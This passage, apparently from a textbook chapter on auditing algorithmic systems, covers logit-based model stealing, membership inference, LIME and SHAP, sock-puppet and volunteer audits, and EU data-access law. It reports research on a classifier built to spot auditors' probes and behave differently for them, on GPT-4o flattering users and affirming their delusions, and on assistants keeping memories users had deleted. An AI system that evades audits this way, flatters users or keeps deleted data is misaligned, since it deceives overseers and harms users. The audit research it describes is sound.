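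Here *h* is the hidden state, a list of *d* numbers that summarises the text so far. *W* is a fixed matrix with *d* columns and one row for each token, and *z* is the list of scores. The model's hidden dimension, *d*, is usually far smaller than its vocabulary, perhaps 4,096 against 100,000. Every list of scores is a combination of the same *d* columns of *W*, whatever the prompt.

A toy model shows why this reveals *d*. Suppose it has three tokens, a hidden dimension of two, and a matrix *W* with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The third score always equals the sum of the first two. Two prompts might give (2, 1, 3) and (1, 4, 5), and a third might give (3, 5, 8), which is the sum of the first two lists. No matter how many prompts the investigator tries, at most two of the lists are independent, so the hidden dimension must be two. In general, if the investigator makes enough varied lists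 the columns of a matrix, its rank (the number of independent columns) is *d*. Rounding errors blur the count a little, but the drop in variation after the *d*-th direction is usually easy to see.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, applied this idea to commercial models. They confirmed hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048 for OpenAI's Ada and Babbage, and recovered each model's whole matrix *W*, up to some unavoidable ambiguity, for under $20. They also found the exact hidden dimension of GPT-3.5-turbo. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, used the same property of the scores to estimate that model's dimension at about 4,096. They point out that this property also helps auditors, because the set of possible score lists can identify a model and reveal certain kinds of update.

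The hidden dimension gives a rough idea of a model's size, but the total number of weights also depends on the number of layers. Log-probabilities can expose other details of how a provider runs a model. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues could identify the number format of a model's scores from a single API call. They found a 32-bit format in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a 16-bit format in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

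None of this works well from text alone, because the investigator would have to sample repeatedly to estimate thousands of probabilities precisely. The production models at risk were those whose APIs exposed full log-probabilities or a "logit bias", a setting that lets customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. After Carlini and colleagues disclosed the problem privately, Google changed its API, and OpenAI followed in March 2024. Cai and colleagues report that several major providers removed or restricted logit bias. These changes protected trade secrets but made outside testing somewhat harder. The trade-off remains, as Charnock and colleagues list the exposure of hidden dimensions among the security risks of giving evaluators grey-box access.

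### What the developer trained it on

Membership inference means deciding, from a model's behaviour, whether a record was in its training data. An applicant might want to know whether the CV vendor had trained its model on an application they sent to another employer. The basic test uses the model's loss on the text, which is the average of −log *p* over the text's tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gives each token. Training lowers the loss on the texts it uses, so an unusually low loss suggests that the text was one of them.

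This usually requires log-probabilities for a text the investigator supplies, and many APIs return them only for text the model generates. The loss also depends on how predictable the text is, so a standard cover letter can have a low loss even in a model that was not trained on it.

Membership inference is weak on large language models even with full access to probabilities. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried several versions of the test on open models whose training data they knew, and most did barely better than guessing. Developers train these models on enormous collections, often in only about one pass, so a single document leaves little trace. It can also be unclear what counts as a member, because a document outside the collection may share many phrases with documents inside it. Some earlier successes depended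 on dates. If all the non-members are newer than the training data, a test can score well just by recognising recent text.

Stronger tests compare the model with reference models trained with and without the text. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran such tests on models of up to a billion parameters in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. The tests beat guessing, but their AUC stayed below 0.7 in realistic conditions, and an outsider could hardly afford to train reference models for a leading commercial system.

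The evidence is better for whole collections, because many faint signals add up. Suppose training shifts a document's score by a tenth of a standard deviation. That shift is too small to detect in one document. But with 1,000 suspected documents and 1,000 comparable ones that the developer can't have used, the difference between the two groups' average scores is more than twice its standard error. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) combined signals in roughly this way, and could distinguish the training and test portions of known collections without a false positive. In practice, comparable documents are hard to find. A publisher could use unpublished drafts if they resemble the published articles closely enough.

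*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a test for benchmarks that needs no comparison documents. If the order of a benchmark's questions is arbitrary, a model that never trained on it should assign the published order no higher probability than a random shuffle. A clearly higher probability for the published order is therefore evidence that the model trained on the published file. The test worked on a model with 1.4 billion parameters and test sets of 1,000 questions, but it too needs log-probabilities.

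Text-only replies can still provide strong evidence that a model was trained on a text if the model reproduces a long, distinctive passage word for word. Investigators have to rule out that the product looked the passage up online. Failure to reproduce the passage proves very little, since a model can learn from a text without memorising it.

### Explanations built from queries

Investigators often want to know which parts of an input produced a score, and several tools try to find out by sending altered copies of it. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the system near one input. For a rejected applicant, the program makes hundreds of altered copies of the CV, obtains their scores, and fits a weighted sum *g* of the CV's features that minimises

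Σ *w*(*x*′) × ( *f*(*x*′) − *g*(*x*′) )²

where *f* is the CV tool, *x*′ is an altered copy, and *w* gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. If experience has the largest coefficient in *g*, the program reports it as the main influence on this applicant's score.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2017, divides the score among the features instead. It averages what each feature adds to the score over every order in which the features could be added. Suppose a CV scores 0.3 without the applicant's experience or test mark, 0.5 with experience alone, 0.4 with the test mark alone, and 0.9 with both. Experience adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its share is 0.35. The test mark adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its share is 0.25. The two shares add up to 0.6, the full rise from 0.3 to 0.9.

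Both methods describe how the score varies, but neither reveals the vendor's reasons or the steps inside the model. They also query the model with odd inputs. Leaving a feature out usually means replacing it with values from other applicants, which can produce a record of a 21-year-old with 30 years' experience.

A provider can mislead explanation tools that probe its system with artificial inputs. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a classifier from the COMPAS data that used only race to classify real defendants. A second component recognised the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, and for those the system used an irrelevant feature instead. LIME's explanations then generally pointed to the irrelevant feature, though the method worked somewhat less well against SHAP. Because the system detects unnatural inputs, the provider doesn't have to identify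 auditors, as it would if it kept a separate model for them. Pairs of realistic CVs that differ in a name would be much harder to detect this way.

### When no test of the replies can help

Some facts about a system cannot be inferred from its replies. Two systems are indistinguishable under a set of permitted queries if they give the same replies with the same probabilities to every query or sequence of queries in the set. A fact is identifiable if it is the same for all systems that are indistinguishable in this sense. If it differs between them, no analysis of the replies can determine it, even with unlimited queries. By contrast, a test that misses a 10% substitution in 200 requests might detect it with more requests.

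The matrix *W* has both kinds of fact in it. For any invertible matrix *A*,

*W h* = ( *W A* )( *A*⁻¹ *h* )

so a model with the matrix *WA* and the hidden state *A*⁻¹*h* gives exactly the same scores as the original. This is the ambiguity that Carlini and colleagues couldn't remove. Yet *W* and *WA* have the same number of columns, so the hidden dimension is identifiable even though the individual entries of *W* are not.

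Whether a hidden fact can be identified depends on the type of access. The experience rule and the sex-based rule give identical results in a file that records only sex and the decision, but an investigator can tell them apart with two well-chosen queries. Likewise, log-probabilities can distinguish two models that produce identical text at temperature zero.

A rule that applies only to CVs containing one secret phrase is identifiable in principle, because some permitted query would expose it, though an investigator could search for years without finding that query. A hidden objective that never affects a reply isn't identifiable, and neither is much of a system's history. If the CV vendor could have produced exactly the same model with or without a batch of stolen applications, an investigator can't tell from the replies whether the vendor used them, and would need its training records.

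## Testing from the user's side

The CV tool's API returns a score, but applicants see only an invitation or a rejection, so an investigator who wants to know what happens to them has to apply as they do. This is user-side access, which relies on the interface and accounts that ordinary users have. Much of the research on social media feeds, search engines and online ads depends on it, because outsiders can seldom run the ranking through an API.

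An account lets the investigator test the complete product, with its filters, cut-offs and page design. It also brings in ranking (the order in which a site lists things) and personalisation, because the site knows something about the account. In the formula *y* = *f*(*x*, *s*, *ε*), an API query often leaves out the stored context *s*. On a feed, *s* also changes with use. If *b* is what the user does on seeing an output, such as liking or skipping a post, then

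next *s* = *h*(*s*, *y*, *b*)

where *h* is the platform's rule for updating what it stores. The posts a person sees today affect what they click, and their clicks affect the posts they see tomorrow.

This loop makes experiments harder. Two accounts that start out identical can diverge because one happened to be shown a football video.

User-side testing is also slow. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent at most 150 test questions through chat websites every three hours, to respect the providers' limits and avoid bot detection. At that pace, the 2,000 CV queries from the API test would take about 40 hours.

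### Scraping

A scraping program loads pages as a browser would, so scraping suits questions about what a site shows to any visitor, such as prices, search results or ads. Its main weakness is that a scraper usually has no user history that the site could use to personalise its pages.

For *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) searched for 2,184 full names on google.com and on reuters.com, a news site to which Google supplied ads, and collected the ads that appeared, about a third of them with software and the rest by hand. Sweeney had found the full names online, starting from 63 first names that are much more common among either Black or white Americans. Sweeney cleared the browser's cookies before every search so that one search could not influence the next. Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records, had the most ads, and some of them suggested that the person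 named had an arrest record.

| Site | First name | Instant Checkmate ads | Share suggesting an arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| reuters.com | Black-identifying | 488 | 60% |
| reuters.com | White-identifying | 638 | 48% |
| google.com | Black-identifying | 366 | 92% |
| google.com | White-identifying | 66 | 80% |

If names made no difference, chance would produce a gap as large as the one on Reuters less than one time in 1,000. (The paper gives a conflicting total for the arrest ads in one place, but its test statistic matches the counts used here.)

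The percentages understate the difference on Google because they leave out names that drew no ad from the company. Google showed about 40 arrest ads per 100 names for the 835 names with a Black-identifying first name, and about 4 per 100 for the 1,349 with a white-identifying one.

Sweeney searched for each name once per site. That is enough to compare groups, but it doesn't show whether a particular person's name would bring up the same ad the next day. Instant Checkmate maintained that it had given Google the same ad texts for groups of last names, whatever the first name. A scraper can't check this, because it records only the ad that won the space.

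### Duplicate accounts and noise

Two people who search for the same words can get different results for reasons unrelated to who they are. The search engine may have updated its index between searches, answered from different data centres, or put one person in an experiment. Earlier searches can also change the results. In one test from Boston, searching for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters brought up the chain's Hawaiian shops. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of a 2013 paper, found that this effect wore off after ten minutes, so the researchers waited 11 minutes between searches.

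They dealt with the remaining noise by using duplicate control accounts. Two accounts with identical settings and histories send the same query at the same moment, so any difference between their results must be noise. The estimate is then

personalisation = P(user's result differs from control's) − P(control's differs from duplicate's)

If a user's results differ from the control's 20% of the time, and the two controls differ from each other 8% of the time, personalisation accounts for about 12 percentage points of the user's difference.

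Hannák and colleagues paid 200 Google users $2 each to route their browsers through the researchers' server while a web page ran 80 searches. Each time a user's search ran, the server sent the same query from two fresh accounts, which served as controls. The users' results differed from the control results more often than the two controls differed from each other, by 11.7 percentage points on Google and by 15.8 points among 100 Bing users. Results near the top of the page varied less than those further down.

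The researchers then created their own accounts to find out which factors changed Google's results. The test of gender, for example, used one male account, one female, one "other", and a second female account as the duplicate. Each account ran 120 searches a day for 30 days. Similar tests covered age, browser, and the search and browsing habits typical of different incomes and ethnic groups. Only being logged in and the location of the computer's IP address changed the results by more than the noise.

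All of the real users' searches reached Google from the same IP address, yet many people got results for shops in other places, so Google was presumably using a location stored with their accounts. The artificial accounts had no such history, so a null result from new accounts is weak evidence about accounts that people have used for years.

The figures are for search engines in 2012 and 2013, but the design still works. On the CV tool's portal, two matched accounts that submit the same CV under the same name would serve the same purpose as the control pairs in the API test.

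### Sock puppets

The investigator chooses a sock puppet's age, location and interests, uses the account to browse as a user would, often with software, and records everything the platform shows it. Because the investigator knows the account's whole history, this method gives the best control over *s*. It supports conclusions about how the platform responds to a given kind of behaviour, but real people may not behave that way.

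Keeping the puppet accounts running takes considerable work. Researchers rented 100 home internet addresses for *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) so that their puppets would appear to be in the United States, and they kept logins to a minimum. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of the ads TikTok shows to minors, mentions the risk of bans, the cost of computers that can analyse video as it plays, and the need for people to monitor the puppets throughout. Its main data cover four topics, one location and ten days, and each puppet had a single interest, unlike real teenagers, who have several.

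Older puppets followed fixed scripts, such as watching every video about one subject. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to choose each puppet's actions. They ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days around and after the 2024 US election. Each account had one of 14 personas, based on census data and a survey of political types. The model read each post and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on.

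The design separates what a user is from what a user does. If *π* is the persona's way of behaving and *Y* is some feature of the feed, such as the share of toxic posts, the effect of showing age 55 instead of 25 is

Δ = E[*Y* | age 55, *π*] − E[*Y* | age 25, *π*]

Both accounts follow the same instructions, so only the age visible to X differs. With real people, *π* would also change, because 55-year-olds and 25-year-olds click on different things.

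X's algorithmic feed contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning content than its chronological feed. Left-leaning content did not increase significantly overall, and right-leaning personas saw less of it in the algorithmic feed. The chronological feed shows only posts from accounts that the sock-puppet account follows, so these comparisons depend partly on which accounts each puppet followed.

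The evidence that X responded to age, gender or location is weaker. Averaged over all personas, the effects were mostly indistinguishable from zero. For individual personas, about twice as many effects were significant as chance would produce, so roughly half of those findings are probably false alarms.

Sample size explains some of this. The puppets received over 200,000 posts, but posts shown to the same account are not independent. With about 180 posts per account, a correlation of only 0.05 between them makes the standard error about three times what it would be if they were independent. Each persona had 80 accounts, about 20 in each of four conditions. A simple comparison of two groups of 20 can reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more.

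### Puppets with real histories

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, gave their puppets the viewing histories of real people to try to settle a disagreement between earlier studies. In some, puppets that followed YouTube's recommendations got politically slanted videos, which suggested that the recommender was at fault, but records of real viewers showed no general drift toward radical videos. Neither kind of study compared what a person chose to watch with what the same person would have watched by following the recommendations.

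The researchers took 125 histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing the market research firm Nielsen records. For each history, four puppets watched the same 60 videos. One then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had chosen. The others followed a rule, such as always playing the video YouTube listed as "up next". The difference in partisanship,

preference = (person's own choices) − (rule-following puppet's videos)

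is the part that the recommender can't account for. It was positive for all three rules, and largest for people who watched the most far-right content. On average, following the recommendations led to less partisan viewing than those people chose for themselves.

Another experiment switched puppets from a far-right history to a moderate one. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 moderate videos, whether the puppet had previously watched 30 or 120 far-right videos. The homepage took longer to adjust, and took longest after the 120-video history. So how much training a puppet needs depends on which part of the product the investigator is studying.

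Replaying a person's real viewing history makes a puppet more realistic, but it doesn't prove that YouTube offers both of them similar videos. The researchers couldn't check this because Nielsen's data record the pages people visited, not the recommendations they saw. The puppets also watched each video for half as long as the person had, and compressed months of viewing into two or three days. The results apply only to YouTube after its 2019 algorithm changes, which the company said had sharply reduced viewing of borderline content.

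### Volunteers and donated records

In crowd-sourced collection, real users carry out an assigned task, as Hannák and colleagues' participants did. In data donation, they share records of their ordinary use. EU data protection law supports this by letting people request a copy of their personal data from a company and pass it on. Either method can show how a system treats accounts with years of real history, which puppet accounts lack. The main weakness is that the investigator can't control that history and usually knows little about it. Donated records can also have gaps, as the Nielsen data do.

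*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) compares the answers chatbot users receive with those returned through an API. In the study, 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users pasted 13 prompts into their own accounts and copied the answers into a survey, which was kept short because people had dropped out of longer ones in pilot tests. The researchers also sent the prompts repeatedly to the same models through an API. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of API answers but only 35% of the answers users received.

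Personal history is a likely reason for the greater variety, but the design can't isolate its effect because the website and the API may differ in other ways. A few new accounts with no history on the same websites would have provided a control.

Wang, Ho and Koyejo also tried to imitate real users through the API. Putting a user's past conversations before the question produced less variety than real accounts, while giving the model a short description of the user tended to produce more. Neither method is a good substitute for real accounts yet, but researchers can use the comparison to see how far off their simulated users are.

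### Advertiser accounts

Anyone can open an advertiser account, pay for an ad, and read the platform's report on who saw it. The investigator controls the ad, the budget and the target audience, and the platform shows the ad to real users, who don't have to volunteer. This makes advertiser accounts a good way to study how a platform chooses among eligible viewers. The main weakness is that the investigator sees only totals and has to trust the platform's count.

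Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent over $8,500 on Facebook ads. They ran ads at the same time with the same targeting, so any difference in who saw them came from Facebook's delivery system or from competition with other advertisers. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber job ads, 85% female for supermarket cashier ads, and 75% Black for taxi job ads.

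Facebook reports viewers' gender but not their race, so the researchers inferred race from location. They used North Carolina's public voter records to build an audience of 400,000 white voters from one set of media markets and 400,000 Black voters from another. Facebook reports how many people saw an ad in each market, and the researchers used those counts to estimate how many viewers were white and how many were Black. They built a second audience with the regions swapped to check that the results did not simply reflect where people lived. About 10% of views came from outside the chosen markets, and the researchers couldn't assign a race to those.

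Ali and colleagues then looked for the cause. Budget was one factor. The same ad reached an audience that was over 55% male on the lowest budgets and under 45% male on the highest, probably because other advertisers bid more for women. The picture in the ad also mattered, possibly because users clicked on some pictures more than others. To test that, they made stereotypically male and female images more than 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but the file still contained the picture. Facebook still delivered the ads to different audiences. Since viewers couldn't see the pictures, Facebook's software was very likely classifying the images itself.

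Ali and colleagues could test more than Sweeney because they controlled the ads they ran, while Sweeney could only collect ads that others had placed. But their percentages describe only those particular ads, and they say they can't tell how housing or job ads are delivered in general.

### Altering what volunteers see

According to *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a browser extension can intercept the data that fills a feed and reorder the posts before the user sees them. This lets researchers run randomised experiments on real people's feeds without the platform's help. The results show how people respond to a different feed, but not how the platform's own algorithm ranks posts.

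*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; revised version in *Science*, 2025) reports an experiment on X, run through a browser extension with 1,256 people before the 2024 US election. A language model identified political posts that expressed hostility to opponents or to democratic norms. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then for a week moved those posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to others'. Control groups used the same extension without reordering, so everyone had the same delay of about three seconds when the feed first loaded.

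Participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts raised the rating by 2.11 degrees relative to the control groups (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06), and seeing more lowered it by 2.48 degrees (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term trend in US polarisation. Both intervals come close to zero, so the effects could be much smaller, but they went in opposite directions in the two experiments, as the theory predicts. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their use of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

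An extension can rearrange only the posts the platform has already sent, so to add hostile posts, the researchers had to take them from other participants' feeds. The study also doesn't establish that X's algorithm polarises people, since that would require comparing X's ranking with an alternative.

### Chat assistants

Chat products call for the same methods, because some of their behaviour appears only over a long conversation or across several conversations. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to someone who is losing touch with reality. They opened new ChatGPT Plus accounts and used another language model, Kimi K2, to write the user's messages, which research assistants pasted into the website by hand, one at a time. The team ran 14 opening scenarios with both GPT-4o and GPT-5, each for 20 turns, then repeated all 28 conversations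 through the API. The results were noticeably different.

On the website, GPT-4o's replies contained about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5's, weighted by severity. This included flattering the user, escalating the drama and treating delusions as true. The two models referred users to outside help about equally often, but the timing differed. GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn, so testing only the opening exchange would have been misleading.

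Human graders agreed only moderately on individual behaviours (a correlation of 0.41), though the main results held whichever grader the researchers used. The researchers also simulated the user. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) finds that simulated users are wordier than real ones, more easily satisfied and more inclined to praise the chatbot, so tests that rely on them may make chatbots look better than they are.

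Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats so that one conversation could not affect the next, but this left out memory, which lets an assistant use what someone told it weeks ago. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested memory in *FORGETMENOT*. In June and July 2026 they held about 3,800 conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika through accounts belonging to two invented people. They mentioned personal details in some conversations and tried to get the assistant to repeat them in later ones. The details were unusual, so a correct answer probably came from the account's memory rather than a guess.

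The list of memories that users can view contained about 20% less than the assistants had stored. After the researchers deleted everything, all five assistants still revealed some of the details. This is strong evidence that deletion can fail, since one distinctive detail is enough to show it. The test used only two personas, so it is weaker evidence of how often deletion fails for real users. An assistant may also have kept details that it didn't repeat, so a detail's absence from its answers doesn't prove that it was deleted.

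### Control against realism

Sock puppets and volunteers have nearly opposite strengths. With sock puppets, an investigator can change one feature, hold the rest fixed and repeat the test. But the investigator also decides how the puppets behave, so they may represent a kind of user who hardly exists. Volunteers are real users, but they differ from each other in many ways that the investigator can't see.

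Even a perfect set of puppets leaves a gap between the experiment and the user base. Suppose Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on are the effects of an age change on each persona. The average effect on real users is

*w*₁Δ₁ + *w*₂Δ₂ + …

where each *w* is the share of real users who resemble that persona. Morosini and colleagues ran 80 accounts for each persona, which amounts to giving all 14 the same weight. Outsiders seldom know the true shares. Volunteers would supply them, if the people who volunteer were typical.

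They usually aren't. Piccardi and colleagues recruited through two survey companies, and their records show where people dropped out.

| Stage | Bovitz | CloudResearch |
|---|---|---|
| Began the screening | 4,293 | 1,333 |
| Installed the extension and opened X | 1,753 | 1,036 |
| Supplied enough posts to assess | 1,688 | 998 |
| Had at least 5% political posts in their feed | 1,373 | 604 |
| Enrolled | 1,155 | 508 |
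| Finished the study | 798 | 458 |

Only 22% of those who began the screening finished the study. Most of the people lost early at Bovitz were using phones or unsupported browsers. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about people who use X on a phone, and none about those whose feeds contain almost no politics. Two thirds of the people who finished were Democrats. Hannák and colleagues' sample skewed young, and some users of Internet Explorer couldn't get the researchers' settings to work.

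People with extreme habits are especially hard to recruit, though investigators often want to study them most. Among 4,583 frequent YouTube viewers in the Nielsen panel, Hosseinmardi and colleagues found only 90 with heavy far-right viewing. At that rate, a volunteer study of 200 frequent viewers would include about four of them, even if they were as willing as anyone else to take part. Children are missing because researchers generally need a parent's consent to study them, but researchers can register a puppet as a 15-year-old.

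Replaying real people's histories is a reasonable compromise, because the behaviour is real and the investigator still controls the experiment. But it requires a large panel, and few investigators have one.

### Terms of service and computer-misuse law

Platforms' terms of service commonly forbid fake accounts and automated collection, which prohibits most sock puppets and much scraping. A platform that discovers either can close the accounts or sue for breach of contract. Researchers who collect data through volunteers still face this risk. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension collected the political ads that volunteers had seen.

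Researchers in the United States also used to worry about prosecution. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms counted. Several researchers, including Christian Sandvig, lead author of *Auditing Algorithms*, sued the government over this. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district court concluded that breaking a site's terms is not in itself a crime under the act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court also read the act narrowly.

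Morosini and colleagues cite the Sandvig case as having allowed researchers to violate terms of service. This overstates the ruling, which concerned criminal law and left platforms free to enforce their terms in other ways. Other countries also have their own computer-misuse laws. Morosini and colleagues did consult a law clinic, and their puppets never posted, which limited the effect on other users. Ali and colleagues took similar care by linking their ads to real websites on the advertised subject.

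### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a legal right to data from the largest platforms and search engines, which are those that reach at least 10% of the EU's population (about 45 million people) each month. Article 40 requires these services to provide data for studying systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or to children.

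*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a page from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two ways for researchers to get data from platforms. Eligible researchers can request data that is already public, such as posts and view counts, directly from the platform. For data that outsiders can't normally see, a national regulator first has to vet the researchers and their project. Many applications go through Ireland because so many platforms have their European headquarters there.

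The vetted route opened in October 2025. The European Commission's rules for it mention data on what individual users were shown and the results of platforms' own experiments. Such data could fill the gap in the YouTube study by showing which videos the site had recommended to the people whose histories the puppets replayed. But Article 40 gives researchers only a right to receive data, not to run sock puppets or change what anyone sees, and they still depend on the platform to supply complete data. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) used sock puppets on TikTok and Instagram to check how much of the content users see is returned by the official research APIs.

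Enforcement has concentrated on X. In December 2025, the Commission fined the company €120 million in its first decision that a platform had broken the act. One violation was that X's terms barred even eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves, including by scraping. The act can therefore limit what a platform's terms forbid, at least for public data. In October 2025, the Commission had also issued preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok over researchers' access to data.

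In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's corrective plan and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). The fine is still in dispute, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will join Musk's attempt to overturn it.

The act has also begun to apply to chat assistants. In August 2026, the Commission added ChatGPT to its list as a very large search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Bruns (2026) explains in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* that the act has no category for large AI platforms, and that ChatGPT qualified because it now includes search. The extra duties begin four months after a company is notified, so researchers should be able to start requesting ChatGPT data under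 Article 40 around the end of 2026.

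## What documentation can and cannot show

Data requested under Article 40 can show researchers what a platform did to its users. The platform's reasons are more likely to be in design papers, staff handbooks and internal test reports. These documents are often the only evidence of what a developer was trying to do and which risks it knew about, but they are much weaker evidence of how the finished system behaves.

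### Six kinds of document

An investigator may receive documents about a system's intended behaviour, its training data, its design and objectives, its deployment settings, its provider's own test results, or its safeguards. For the CV tool, these could include, in the same order, a policy that age must not affect scores, a summary of the CVs in the training data, a note that the model predicts which applicants past recruiters invited, the employer's cut-off, a pre-launch bias test, and a rule that sends borderline cases to a human recruiter.

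Charnock and colleagues sort such information into minimal, substantial and comprehensive tiers, which form the information part of their access levels AL1 to AL3. They set tiers for four of the six kinds of information. They count a specification of intended behaviour as minimal information about training, and have no separate row for design and objectives.

| Kind | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
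|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Excluded topics and sources; subjects covered in fine-tuning | Share of text on subjects with harmful uses; estimates of what got past the filters | Full breakdown; how staff selected and cleaned the data; controlled searches of it |
| Deployment settings | System prompt; tools and permissions | Non-public tool configurations; settings for how the model picks words | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
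| Provider's own tests | Statements about the tests, including conflicting results | Methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals | Full reports and red-team transcripts |
| Safeguards | List of safeguards and known weaknesses | Thresholds, design and error rates of filters | Direct access to filters; the data used to train refusals |

More detail lets an investigator design more specific tests. If the CV vendor says only that it trained the model on past applications, the investigator has little to go on. If it adds that 18% of them came from women, a test for a gap between men and women becomes an obvious priority. With controlled searches of the data, the investigator could count how often past recruiters rejected women with career breaks. (At that point, the investigator is running queries, so the top tier isn't purely documentation.)

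Companies have some good reasons to withhold the higher tiers. Charnock and colleagues warn that full test transcripts could reveal information about dangerous pathogens or ways to bypass the safeguards. They suggest redaction, non-disclosure agreements and servers with time-limited access.

Public documents can be very general. OpenAI describes the training data of GPT-5.4 Thinking as diverse datasets that include public internet text, material from partners, and information from users and human trainers, a description that would fit almost any large language model.

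### The underspecification argument

Cen and Alur argue that documents about training and design can't establish how a system behaves. Their argument runs as follows.

1. A model's behaviour depends on its weights.
2. The weights depend on everything that went into training: the data, the architecture, the objective, the settings of the learning algorithm and the random numbers it started from.
3. A document about the data, the procedure or the design covers only some of these, so many different models fit it.
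4. Those models can differ in accuracy, fairness, or whatever else the investigator wants to know.

An investigator who has only the documents therefore can't tell which of these models the company deployed. Researchers call this underspecification, or model multiplicity.

The fourth premise is the least obvious, since one might expect models trained in the same way on the same data to behave alike. Suppose the CV model computes

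score = *a* × (years since graduation) + *b* × (years of experience)

and nobody in the training data ever took a career break, so the two numbers are always equal. Any weights with *a* + *b* = 0.1 then give identical scores on the training data. Ordinary gradient-based training changes both weights by the same amount at each step, because their inputs are identical, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value. One run might end with *a* = 0.06 and *b* = 0.04, and another with the reverse.

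A woman who graduated ten years ago and has four years' experience scores 0.76 under the first model and 0.64 under the second. If the cut-off is 0.7, she is invited only under the first model. The vendor could disclose its data, code and objective without revealing which model it had deployed, but a single query with her CV would show which one was in use.

The argument doesn't apply to every part of a system. If the portal's code rejects anyone who answers "no" to a question about work permits, reading the code is enough to know what happens to them. Some documents include the weights, which effectively makes them the model. A document can also rule out some possibilities while leaving many others open. For example, if it shows that a tool never receives an applicant's age, the tool can't use age directly, though it may still use the graduation date.

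### Purpose, process and known risks

Queries can't show what a developer intended, or whether it dealt with a problem it knew about. Cen and Alur, who want black-box access to be the minimum for any audit, accept this limit and note that intent affects culpability under much of US law.

Cen and Alur's main example is Facebook. Around 2017, one of the objectives behind its News Feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a like. In a simplified version of this ranking, a post with 100 likes and 10 angry reactions scores 150 and ranks above a post with 140 likes. If reactions and likes had equal weight, the first post would score 110 and rank below the second. Facebook's data scientists later found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. According to Cen and Alur, the company did not detect the problem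 until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021.

Sock puppets might have detected more angry posts in the feed, but they could hardly have shown that someone had chosen the number five. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify that choice. But nobody could have identified the harm from the number alone. Facebook's staff needed data on real posts to find out what kind of content attracted the angry emoji.

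X voluntarily released the design of its recommender, which Cen and Alur call a "skeleton" because it shows the components and how they connect but leaves out the weights. The release showed that X takes half of a user's content from accounts the user follows and half from other accounts. This helps in planning a sock-puppet study, because the accounts each puppet follows affect much of its feed. But the design doesn't show whether the feed favours right-leaning posts, so Morosini and colleagues had to run accounts on X to measure that.

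Code can also reveal a safeguard that nobody used. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined the code of a model that Rotterdam used to look for welfare fraud. The code included a script for checking whether people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among those with high scores. The city's handbook for data scientists didn't mention the script, and the city confirmed that it had not used the script. However, Rotterdam said it had suspended the model because similar internal assessments found bias.

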